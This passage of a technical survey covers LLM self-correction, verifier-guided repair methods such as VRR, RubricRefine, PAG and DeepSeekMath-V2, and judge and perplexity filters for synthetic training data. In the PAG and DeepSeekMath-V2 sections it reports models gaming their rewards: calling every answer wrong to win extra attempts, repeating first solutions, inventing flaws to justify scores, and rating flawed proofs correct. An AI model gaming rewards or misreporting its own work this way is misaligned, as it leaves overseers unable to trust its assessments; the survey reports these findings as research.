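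The example assumes that a rewrite spoils flagged and unflagged answers equally often. That may be optimistic, because the rewriting model may misclassify the same good answers as the judge. The gain of 36 would disappear if the rewrite spoiled 60% of the good answers the judge had flagged.

### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticizes it in ordinary prose and revises it. They reported better outputs without any training. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), they found that models that look for errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback tend to make their answers worse. The paper also cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, in which successful self-correction repeatedly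 depended on reliable error detection. Other work it cites found that self-correction helped on some tasks with easily checked constraints but not on open reasoning.

Some apparent corrections change only the format of an answer. *The Calibration Floor* describes how a grading program may fail to extract an answer from the first draft but succeed with the second, and so count the answer as corrected. The early gain of Qwen2.5-3B under self-certainty training came largely from such format changes.

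Outside information can greatly reduce the damage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested models that correct speech transcripts. When a model corrected its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free ones, depending on the collection. With access to the audio, it did so in only 1.0% to 2.6%. In one case, the text-only model changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The audio also made the model more cautious, so it fixed slightly fewer errors. When the transcripts came from a different system, the audio reduced damage and increased repairs.

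But outside help is useful only if it is better than what the model already has. In *Correction and Corruption*, one model received another's worked solution to each of 500 questions. Given a Mistral model's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

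### Revising only after a failed check

A model can use a separate score to decide when to leave an answer alone. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe estimates whether an answer is correct from the activations behind its last 16 tokens, without generating any text. Its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five math tests, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 when Llama rated its own confidence from 1 to 10.

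When Piotrowski and colleagues had Llama revise every answer, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. Revising only the answers with low LiLaVe scores raised accuracy substantially on linear equations and on a harder variant of GSM8K, and slightly on two other tests. These gains come from using the best score threshold for each test, which a developer would have to find on separate data.

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its own answers. During reinforcement learning, the model solves a problem, judges its solution and writes a second one only if it judges the first one wrong. The known answer determines the reward for each step. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 before and after self-correction.

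| Model | Untrained: first / final answer | PAG: first / final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 53.2% / 52.4% | 62.2% / 65.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 28.7% / 26.6% | 35.1% / 36.7% |

Training turned self-correction's small loss in accuracy into a small gain. The Qwen model recognized 65.8% of its own wrong answers, up from 4.4%, and still accepted 91.2% of its right ones. At those rates, about 25 of every 100 first answers were wrong and flagged as wrong. Since accuracy rose by only 3 points, the model must have failed to fix about two thirds or more of those 25 answers, even though it had recognized the errors.

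When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer during training, it soon learned to repeat its first solution. When they credited the check with rewards for the second solution, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt.

### How LLM-as-an-Improver judges candidates

Selecting the best of several candidates doesn't help if all of them are wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, September 2026) proposes using the judgments used for selection to write better candidates. Its procedure, Verify-Repair-Reselect (VRR), uses one model for every role, with no extra training.

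The system lists the items to check before it reads any candidate answer. Hard items are requirements that every correct answer must meet, and they are the same for a whole dataset. For code, they cover the specification, correct behavior including edge cases, and visible errors such as failed public tests. The model writes soft items for each problem, and these only break near-ties between candidates.

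The verifier then judges each candidate on each item as satisfied, violated or unknown, and has to cite evidence. It ends each judgment with a letter, and the program reads the probability of all three letters, much as Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes". Let $q_S$, $q_V$ and $q_U$ be these probabilities and H their entropy. Each judgment gets a weight

$$w = g\,(1-q_U)\left(1-\frac{H}{\log 3}\right),$$

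where g is 1 if the judgment rests on valid evidence and 0 if it doesn't. An uncertain judgment therefore counts for little. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the item's score is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_t w_t \log\frac{q_{S,t}}{q_{V,t}}\right),$$

where π is a starting value and the sum covers repeated judgments of the same item. A candidate's overall score is the product of its scores on the hard items, so one clear failure pulls the whole score down.

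Suppose π is 0.5 and the verifier judges an item once, with probabilities of 0.9 for satisfied and 0.05 for each of the other two options. The weight is 0.61 and the item's score is 0.85. Three such items give an overall score of 0.62, and five give 0.45. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, three items would give 0.32. Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that the score is not the probability that an answer is correct and that its scale depends on the number of items.

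After judging every item once, the verifier uses its remaining budget on the uncertain judgments most likely to change the ranking. It then compares the top two candidates in both orders, because judges can favor whichever answer comes first.

### The record and the trigger

The system keeps a diagnostic record of each candidate's score, rank and findings. A finding is a strength if the first judgment gave "satisfied" a probability of at least 0.8, a potential issue if "violated" reached 0.8, and an unresolved item if "unknown" reached 0.5. The repair prompt lists at most four strengths, four potential issues and two unresolved items per candidate. It labels the issues as hypotheses and includes an instruction to check them, since the verifier may have been wrong.

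The system writes repairs if either of two conditions holds:

- Every candidate has an overall score below 0.5.
- At least three first judgments on hard items are unresolved.

Otherwise it returns the top candidate. The second condition counts judgments across all candidates, so doubts about weak candidates can trigger repairs even when the top candidate has a high score.

When a condition holds, the model writes three new candidates. The first two are repaired versions of the leader and the runner-up. For the third, the model uses the leader only to look for likely mistakes, then solves the problem from scratch. A program removes duplicates and incomplete answers. New code must also compile and pass the public tests.

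The surviving repairs then compete with the original leader, and the other original candidates drop out. The verifier judges the repairs and the leader from scratch on the same list of items, including the comparison in both orders, so a repair doesn't replace the original automatically.

### What the repairs added

Tomihari and Ichikawa compared VRR with LLM-as-a-Verifier, the selection method of Kwok and colleagues. Both methods started from the same candidates, five for each coding problem and three for every other problem. The table shows accuracy in percent.

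| Benchmark | Gemma 4 31B, selection only | Gemma 4 31B, VRR | Qwen3-32B, selection only | Qwen3-32B, VRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 87.58 | 88.91 | 78.58 | 79.53 |
| HumanEval+ | 95.73 | 95.12 | 84.76 | 85.37 |
| MBPP | 81.75 | 83.07 | 76.46 | 76.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.65 | 85.75 | 75.80 | 76.80 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.30 | 80.30 | 53.03 | 57.07 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.67 | 76.67 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
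| AMC 2023 | 97.50 | 97.50 | 75.00 | 77.50 |
| MATH-500 | 98.40 | 98.80 | 89.20 | 88.60 |

VRR did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three. Most of the differences are small. The gain on AMC, a high-school competition, is one problem, and the largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, is eight questions.

The source of the gains is clearer on LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems. With Gemma, all five candidates were wrong on 117 problems, and VRR solved 18 of these. On problems with both right and wrong candidates, it solved four fewer than selection alone. The net gain of 14 problems therefore came from writing new answers, not from choosing better among the candidates. With Qwen, VRR solved only 7 of the 215 problems where every candidate was wrong.

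In one recovered problem, a program has to find the largest number it can make by merging neighboring numbers in a list, where two numbers can merge only if the left one is no larger than the right one. For 2, 3, 7, 9, 3 the answer is 21. All five candidates merged from left to right, which combines 2, 3 and 7 into 12, a number too large to merge into 9. According to the record, every candidate had failed a public test. The repaired program worked from right to left, merging 7 into 9 first, and passed the hidden tests too. Since five independent samples had contained the same mistake, a sixth might well have contained it too.

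However, Tomihari and Ichikawa did not compare VRR with best-of-N at equal compute. VRR could write three additional candidates, each up to twice as long as the originals, while the baseline got none. Three more ordinary samples would also have given the selector more chances, especially in coding, where a program could have discarded any that failed the public tests. The results therefore don't show how much of VRR's value comes from the diagnostic record and how much from the extra attempts. After the initial sampling, VRR's recorded running time was lower than the baseline's in all eight comparisons they list, but the runs used different batching and caching.

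### RubricRefine

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) has been compared more directly with best-of-N. It is designed for agents that write a short program to call several tools, such as a flight search and a hotel booking. The agent may run its program only once, because even a failed run could change something in the outside world.

From the task and the tools' documentation, the model first writes a rubric, or checklist, which stays the same throughout. The rubric covers the choice of tools, the form of each call, the source of each value and the form of the final output. The same model, acting as verifier, then marks each item as pass or fail, gives reasons and suggested fixes, and assigns a score from 1 to 10. A failure on an important item limits the score:

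- If a required step or tool call is missing, the score can't exceed 4.
- If another critical check fails, it can't exceed 7.
- Scores of 8 and 9 are for programs with only minor problems.
- A score of 10 requires every critical item to pass.

These caps are instructions in the verifier's prompt, so the verifier could in principle break them. The generator revises the program for up to five rounds. The loop ends early if a program scores 10 or if two rounds bring no improvement, and the agent runs the program with the highest score. In one example, a program passed "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool that had no such option. The program would have run without an error message, but the verifier caught the mistake, and the revised version filtered the hotels after the call.

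LeVine and colleagues tested seven models on M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that need several tools. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 62% |
| Self-Refine | 64% |
| Best of 5, by the model's own rating | 62% |
| Best of 5, by a rubric written for the task | 69% |
| Revision after running the program (Self-Debug) | 74% |
| Revision with one generic rubric for all tasks | 78% |
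| RubricRefine | 86% |

Free-form criticism did worse than a single attempt for five of the seven models, in line with Huang, Chen and colleagues' finding. The same kind of loop worked much better with a list of specific checks, and it also beat selection by a task-specific rubric while using less compute. On the five models accessed through commercial services, RubricRefine used 43% to 50% fewer tokens than best-of-5, mainly because about 90% of tasks finished within two rounds.

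The loop can work even if the score isn't well calibrated across its whole range. It stops early only at a score of 10, so calibration matters most there. With Gemma-4-26B as verifier, middling scores were unreliable, but 87% of programs that scored 10 succeeded. In a small test with GPT-4.1, a verifier from another company gave almost the same success rate (86.1% compared with 85.2%), which suggests that the gains didn't come from a model overrating its own output.

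RubricRefine lowered GPT-4o's success rate when the tools' documentation was wrong. LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with incorrect ones, and GPT-4o succeeded 60.0% of the time with one attempt but only 42.1% with RubricRefine, because the rubric contained the wrong names and the loop rewrote correct calls to match. Shortening the descriptions lowered both success rates but left RubricRefine ahead by about 20 points. On API-Bank, where most tasks need just one tool call, RubricRefine made little difference.

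### Falling back on the first draft

Repeated revision can also make an answer worse than the first draft. Liang and Kawaguchi's October 2026 method can undo this. After each round, the system returns the current draft, returns the first draft, or has the judge criticize the current draft and the model revise it again.

Three small statistical models estimate each action's chance of success. Their inputs include the judge's confidence, how strongly it favors keeping the draft over revising it, and how much the last revision changed. The system subtracts penalties for compute and uncertainty from each estimate, then picks the action with the highest result. In the main experiments, the compute penalty for a full round is equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so even a small expected improvement can justify one.

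The experiments tested three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on science, logic, general reasoning and structured short-answer problems. The next table shows the results when every answer went through every round.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Wrong answers the next round fixed | Right answers it spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 65.1% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
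| 3 | 67.3% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 68.8% | | |

The break-even rule explains the drop in the third round. With 68.1% of answers right and 5.8% of those spoiled, rewriting had to fix 12.4% of the wrong answers to break even, but it fixed only 10.1%. The spoil rates are far lower than those implied by the 15-to-30-point losses with LiLaVe's base model. The models here were newer and received a specific criticism, but the experiments differ too much to tell which mattered more.

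Choosing an action for each answer gave 68.4% accuracy with 53% of the compute of four full rounds, while giving every answer two rounds gave 68.1% with 63%. The system returned the first draft in about 8% of cases, and removing that option lowered accuracy by about one percentage point after adjusting for compute. The main benefit over giving every answer two rounds is lower compute, and Liang and Kawaguchi estimate that the savings take about 20,000 questions to make up for the setup. The method also needs refitting whenever the model, the judge or the prompts change.

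### Revising proofs with a trained verifier

The largest system of this kind is DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo et al., 2025). It writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and these often have no final number to check. Its verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

A verifier trained only to match experts' scores could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. Such criticism would be useless for repairing the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Adding this check to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its criticism, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

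The generator had the weakness that Huang, Chen and colleagues described. When it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for both good proofs (weight 0.76) and honest assessment (weight 0.24). After this training, the generator substantially improved its proofs on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist by repeatedly revising them based on its own assessments.

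For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 assessments of each. For each of the 64 proofs with the best average scores, it picks eight assessments, preferably ones that report problems, and writes a revised proof in response to each, making 512 new proofs per round. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 assessments, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The search combines large-scale sampling with repair, so the competition results don't show how much each contributed.

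### A fresh sample or a rewrite

In the 1,000-output example, rewriting the 240 flagged outputs leaves 116 of them good, or 48%. Sampling again is better if the generator's success rate on the flagged prompts is above 48%. If new samples are as good as the first batch, 192 of the 240 will be good, a gain of 112 compared with 36 for rewriting. If the generator always fails on the same prompts, new samples gain nothing, while rewriting still gains 36.

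Small models often do better by sampling a new answer than by repairing a failed one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave code models up to eight attempts per task. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, new samples solved more tasks than repairs did and used less compute. Showing a model its own failed program with uninformative feedback lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 percentage points compared with a new sample, and real error messages did not detectably help. At 7 billion parameters, the best repair method beat new sampling by 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

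*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair compares better with independent sampling as models improve. On HumanEval, it compared five independent samples with up to five successive attempts, in which the model used error messages to repair its previous program. Repair did at least as well for all but the smallest of the four models, which has 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model solved 2.4 percentage points more problems with repair and used less than half as many tokens. For weaker models, the paper suggests repairing errors whose messages point to the cause and resampling when the program runs but gives a wrong result.

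Reviewing an agent's low-scoring steps doesn't always improve its results. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested this on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for agents. When a step scored below a threshold, a second model reviewed the work so far and gave the agent notes to use as it continued. Thresholds of 8 and 5 lowered the success rate from 55.8% to 53.3% and 52.1%, respectively. A threshold of 2 raised it to 56.4%, a gain of one task. Choosing the best of four complete attempts raised it to 63.0% but took much more compute.

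When repair works, most of the benefit comes early. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) studied proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step and reports errors. With equal running time, adding repair to a single sample solved about 2 percentage points more theorems than sampling alone, and the first repair brought nearly all the gain. In some settings, new samples would have been a better use of the time. RubricRefine also made almost all of its gains in its first revision, and PAG's later revisions added much less than its first. A system with compute left after one or two failed repairs may therefore do better to start again.

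## Training-data pipelines that filter and rewrite with judges and likelihood

Developers also filter and rewrite text that will become training data. One model writes many examples, developers filter them with a judge or a likelihood score, and another model trains on what remains. A few bad examples among millions may do little harm, so the test of a filter is whether it improves the trained model. Measuring this takes two training runs, one with the filter and one without.

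### Rewriting answers for a particular model

Training a model on worked solutions to one kind of problem often makes it worse at other tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, reduce this forgetting by rewriting the solutions before training. Experts' solutions are often improbable under the model being trained, and learning improbable text may make the model lose more of its existing abilities.

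Earlier methods had already tried rewriting. In SDFT, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, a prompt shows the model a problem and its expert solution and asks for a new version. Wang and colleagues object that the result is natural only for a model that has the solution and the rewriting instructions in view. During training and use, the model sees only the problem. (Cetin and colleagues' teacher had the same advantage over its student.)

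The alternative is a rewriting agent, made by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen copy of the model that will later learn from the rewrites. The agent writes ten versions of each solution, a program computes a reward for each, and GRPO trains the agent to make higher-reward versions more likely.

### The checks and the likelihood reward

A rewrite first has to pass two checks. A program compares its final answer with the known one. If they match, DeepSeek-V3.2 acts as judge and decides whether the reasoning is sound. A rewrite that fails either check gets a reward of zero, however natural it is. One that passes both gets

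$$r = 1 + \lambda_{\mathrm{dist}}\, r_{\mathrm{dist}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\, r_{\mathrm{div}},$$

where the second term rewards likelihood and the third rewards variety.

The likelihood term starts from the average negative log-probability of the rewrite y under the frozen base model $\pi_0$:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the logarithm of perplexity, so low is good. The base model sees the problem x but not the expert solution, which answers the objection to SDFT. The program then compares each rewrite with the others that passed the checks for the same problem, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1:

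$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{dist}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{\ell}}}.$$

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. A rewrite whose loss equals its group's average scores 0.5, and one with a lower loss scores higher.

In one problem, the task is to find the greatest three-digit base-8 number divisible by 7, which is 777. The expert solution has a loss of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for an SDFT rewrite and 0.44 for the agent's rewrite. If these three texts formed a group, their mean loss would be 0.603 with a standard deviation of 0.124, and their rewards would be 0.25, 0.45 and 0.79, respectively.

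Comparing rewrites within a group removes the effect of the problem, which matters because every solution to an unusual problem may have a high loss. But because the reward is relative, it can't show that all the rewrites are poor. Adding 1 to all three losses would leave the rewards unchanged. Losses of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.43 would give rewards of 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, almost as far apart as in the example, even though the texts are about equally likely.

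Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's rewrite has a low loss in this example because it keeps only the essential steps and follows the model's preferred format. The format is the more convincing explanation, because the agent's rewrite is the longest of the three. It opens by restating the question and repeats the result of one step at the start of the next. This repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the average loss, much as padding does in the RLT's KL term.

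The variety term discourages the agent from repeating the same text. An embedding model turns each passing rewrite into a vector, and each rewrite is rewarded by the amount it raises the average distance between the vectors. Suppose three rewrites pass, two of them identical and the third at a distance of 0.2 from both. The average distance is 0.13 with the third rewrite and 0 without it, so the third gets a reward of 0.13. The identical ones get no reward, because removing either would raise the average.

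### What the models learned and what they kept

Wang and colleagues used 50,000 math problems to train the agent and another 50,000 to fine-tune the models. The agent rewrote the expert solution to each problem in the second set once, and each rewrite went through the same two checks. If a rewrite failed, the expert solution stayed in the dataset. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 75% of the agent's rewrites passed, compared with 66% for SDFT.

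The table gives each model's average accuracy in percent, first on five math tests and then on three general tests with the math questions removed. Mind the Gap rewrites a solution only if the model can't solve the problem itself. The reinforcement-learning row shows the model trained directly with GRPO.

| Training | Llama 1B (math / other) | Llama 3B (math / other) | Mistral 7B (math / other) |
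|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| SDFT | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| Mind the Gap | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 43.2 | 13.6 / 36.3 |
| Rewriting agent | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

After training on expert solutions, the three models scored 4.7, 8.0 and 7.8 points lower on other subjects. After training on the agent's rewrites, they scored only 1.4, 2.0 and 3.0 points lower. Math scores rose about equally with either dataset. The small differences mean little, because a single problem on AMC 2023, one of the five math tests, is worth 2.5 points and can shift the math average by half a point. Direct reinforcement learning preserved other abilities about as well as the rewrites did in the two Llama models,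 but all three models improved less in math.

The fine-tuning loss on the agent's rewrites was also lower from the first step. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because the agent was rewarded for rewrites with a low loss under the starting model.

Wang and colleagues trained new agents with parts of the reward removed, then fine-tuned Llama 3B on each agent's rewrites to find out which parts mattered.

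| Agent's reward | Rewrites that passed | Math | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% |
| No likelihood term | 74.6% | 20.7% | 39.4% |
| No variety term | 75.3% | 20.2% | 40.9% |
| Checks only | 78.3% | 20.1% | 39.2% |

The likelihood term accounts for 3.8 points on subjects other than math and hardly affects math. An agent trained only to pass the checks produced the most acceptable rewrites, but training on them gave the worst models. On subjects other than math, the model trained on its rewrites scored slightly lower than the one trained on SDFT's. So correctness alone doesn't make a text good training data for a particular model. The benefit of the variety term is harder to explain, since the final dataset contains only one version of each solution.

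Another comparison supports putting the checks first. When failed rewrites could still earn the likelihood and variety rewards, the share of rewrites that passed the checks fell to 71.6% and math accuracy fell to 19.5%. Dropping problems whose rewrites failed, instead of keeping the expert solution, lowered math accuracy from 21.1% to 20.3% but raised the score on other subjects from 43.2% to 43.7%.

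The whole process took about 45 GPU-hours for Llama 3B, compared with 5.5 for training on the expert solutions. Most of that time was spent training the agent, which a developer can reuse with the same base model. An agent trained only on math also rewrote answers to medical exam questions. After training on the rewritten answers, Llama 3B scored 63.9% on the medical test and 43.2% on other subjects, compared with 64.8% and 35.6% after training on the original answers. A test on logic problems gave similar results.

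No model in these experiments had more than 7 billion parameters, and nobody compared the judge's verdicts on reasoning with those of human experts. The same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, also trained the agent and approved its final rewrites. If the judge tends to overlook some kind of error, the agent could learn to make that error and the final check would miss it.

### Perplexity cut-offs

Most pipelines use likelihood more simply, to discard texts. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AM-Thinking-v1*, describe a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese property company Beike. Its fine-tuning data consists of about 2.84 million examples with model-written responses, which went through three filters:

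- An earlier 32-billion-parameter model computed the perplexity of each response, and the pipeline discarded those above a threshold. The value of the threshold is not stated.
- A repetition check discarded responses in which a phrase of a certain minimum length repeated back to back.
- A structure check required every response to contain both a reasoning part and an answer, and every conversation to end with the model's turn.

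The pipeline also scored several responses to each question. If a reference answer existed, the score was the share of responses that were correct. Otherwise, a reward model based on a language model rated each response for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the pipeline averaged the three ratings. Averaging lets a high rating on one quality make up for a low rating on another. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response rated 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.2 for correctness and 0.9 for coherence would get 0.67, the same as one rated 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6.

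Ji and colleagues compare the finished model with other leading models. It scored 85.3% on AIME 2024, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 79.8%. This comparison reflects the combined effect of the base model, the choice of questions, the filters and the reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the perplexity cut-off contributed.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) trained a small 5-gram model to score text for *BhashaKritika*, a synthetic dataset of 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it by counting how often such sequences occur in a collection of text. For each language, the pipeline flagged texts whose perplexity was above a cut-off, which by default was the 80th percentile of perplexities in a held-out set.

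By definition, such a cut-off would flag a fifth of the held-out texts. In most languages it flagged well below 20% of the generated texts, which may mean that the generated text was more predictable than the held-out text, rather than better. Manoj and colleagues call the rates for Tamil and Bengali alarmingly high because they exceeded 10%. Those rates were high partly because English names and nouns raised the perplexity of otherwise acceptable text.

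The pipeline also had a language check, which flagged 7.6% of texts on average, often because the model had written in a related language, such as Marathi instead of Hindi. Length rules flagged 2.3%, and a small classifier flagged 3.4% as low quality. The classifier was trained on about 384,000 verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so it imitates a judge with less compute, but it needs retraining for each new style of text. The whole pipeline removed only about 3% of the generated tokens, less than the language check alone flagged. Either the figures come from different samples or flagged texts were not always removed.

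Manoj and colleagues also used the share of discarded text to choose prompts for generating more. When they asked a model to write as an invented person about a matching document, the filters discarded 3.5% of the text, compared with 14.4% for a random document. Comparing discard rates is a quick way to choose prompts, but any bias in the filters also affects the choice.

The training experiments with *BhashaKritika* compared synthetic text with web text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the synthetic text gave similar results overall, better on some tests and worse on others. The experiments did not compare filtered with unfiltered synthetic text, so the effect of the perplexity cut-off on a trained model is unknown.

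### Judge cut-offs

A judge can check a text against its source, which matters in subjects such as law. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers from German statutes at four levels of difficulty. A reviewer based on GPT-4 then answered "Yes" or "No" for each pair, with a one-sentence reason. To get a "Yes", the question had to be answerable from the statute text, the text had to support the whole answer, and the pair could not duplicate another. The pipeline used the reviewer's answer rather than its probability, so the filter could be adjusted only by rewording the prompt.

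| Level | Candidates | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What a provision says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2. A client's question in everyday words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3. A realistic scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4. A scenario involving several provisions | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

Bashir and colleagues write that the rejections are concentrated in Levels 1 and 2, where duplicates are common. This is true of the number of rejections, but the rejection rate was highest at Level 3. The perfect result at Level 4 is also somewhat doubtful, because these were the most complex pairs and the published reviewer prompt is written for a single provision. However, the generator was told to write nothing at this level if it could not construct a valid scenario, which may have kept out weak pairs.

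Training on the filtered data raised Gemma 3 12B's score on open questions about the German Civil Code from 36.8% to 76.4%, as graded by GPT-4.1. A simpler dataset, made without a reviewer, raised it only to 46.6% and made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse. But that dataset also came from a different prompt, had no difficulty levels and contained only 15,734 pairs. Bashir and colleagues left out the reviewer to keep this baseline simple, and they did not train on all 31,777 candidates. Their results support the pipeline as a whole, but the reviewer may account for much of the improvement or almost none of it.

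Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the direct comparison in *FineInstructions*. Their pipeline turns web documents into over a billion question-answer pairs by filling in templates made from real users' queries and taking the answers mostly word for word from the documents. Flow Judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, rates each pair from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query without vague, repetitive or unnecessary content), and the pipeline keeps pairs rated 4 or 5.

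They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from two collections of documents, with and without the judge. MixEval takes questions from many academic tests and has reference answers. In MT-Bench-101 a judge rates responses out of 10, and in AlpacaEval a judge picks the better of two models' responses.

| Documents and filter | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | AlpacaEval wins over unfiltered |
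|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens, unfiltered | 30.1% | 20.2% | 2.6 | |
| 23 billion tokens, judge-filtered | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 | 46.5% |
| 300 billion tokens, unfiltered | 33.3% | 21.8% | 3.6 | |
| 300 billion tokens, judge-filtered | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 | 61.4% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the filter improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval, but the evidence is mixed. With the larger collection, the filtered version clearly beat the unfiltered one on AlpacaEval, but its MixEval scores were essentially unchanged. With the smaller collection, the filtered version lost to the unfiltered one on AlpacaEval, and one MixEval score improved while the other got worse. However, filtering raised the AlpacaEval win rate against models trained on other pipelines' data in all six comparisons, by between 1.5 and 10.2 points.

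The clearest gains came on the two tests where a judge grades open-ended responses without a reference answer. The filter may have improved the model by making its answers more direct, which a test of factual knowledge would hardly measure. It may also have led the model to adopt a style that judges prefer. Human ratings of the two models' responses would help separate these explanations.

### Why the likelihood filter comes first

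The *AM-Thinking-v1* and *BhashaKritika* pipelines both list the perplexity filter before the model that grades quality, mainly because the filter takes less compute. A judge often writes out a reason for its grade, while a 5-gram model only looks up counts.

If a likelihood check costs $c_L$ per text and a judge costs $c_J$, running the check first saves money when it removes more than a fraction $c_L/c_J$ of the texts. The check has to remove more than 2% of the texts if the judge costs 50 times as much, and more than 20% if the judge costs five times as much. A perplexity filter that uses a 32-billion-parameter model might not be worth running before a small judge such as Flow Judge.

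With fixed cut-offs, the order of the two checks doesn't change which texts survive, because each text has to pass both. The order matters when the likelihood score is relative. The rewriting agent's reward compares only rewrites that have already passed the checks, so a natural but wrong solution can't change the scores of the correct ones. There, a program that compares final answers is used instead to limit how many texts reach the judge, which uses more compute.

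A likelihood filter removes garbled text but lets through fluent errors and repetition, so Ji and colleagues' separate repetition check is useful.

A judge can catch repetition and irrelevant answers, but whether it catches other errors depends on what it is given. The German reviewer had only the statute text behind each pair, so it could not detect an exception made by another provision. Patel and colleagues describe Flow Judge's scale as concerning relevance and directness. One of their published examples answers a question about the effects of diabetes with a sentence from an online forum, including the misspellings "accompined" and "xerosomia". A likelihood filter might flag the spelling, but neither it nor the judge would check the medical claim.

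A likelihood filter also leaves the judge with harder cases. Suppose 100 bad texts include 40 garbled ones and 60 that are fluent but wrong, and the judge rejects all the garbled ones and 40 of the fluent ones. Without a likelihood filter, the judge accepts 20 of the 100. If a filter first removes the garbled texts, the judge accepts 20 of the remaining 60, so its false-accept rate rises from 20% to 33%. The final dataset contains the same 20 bad texts either way, but the filter saves 40 calls to the judge.

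## MT-Bench and later tests of judges: how language-model graders err

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human ratings or with answers known to be right. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that judges favored some answers because of their position or length, and perhaps because of which model wrote them. Newer judges show only some of these biases.

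### Agreement with human raters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and every question has a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, and language models judged the same pairs.

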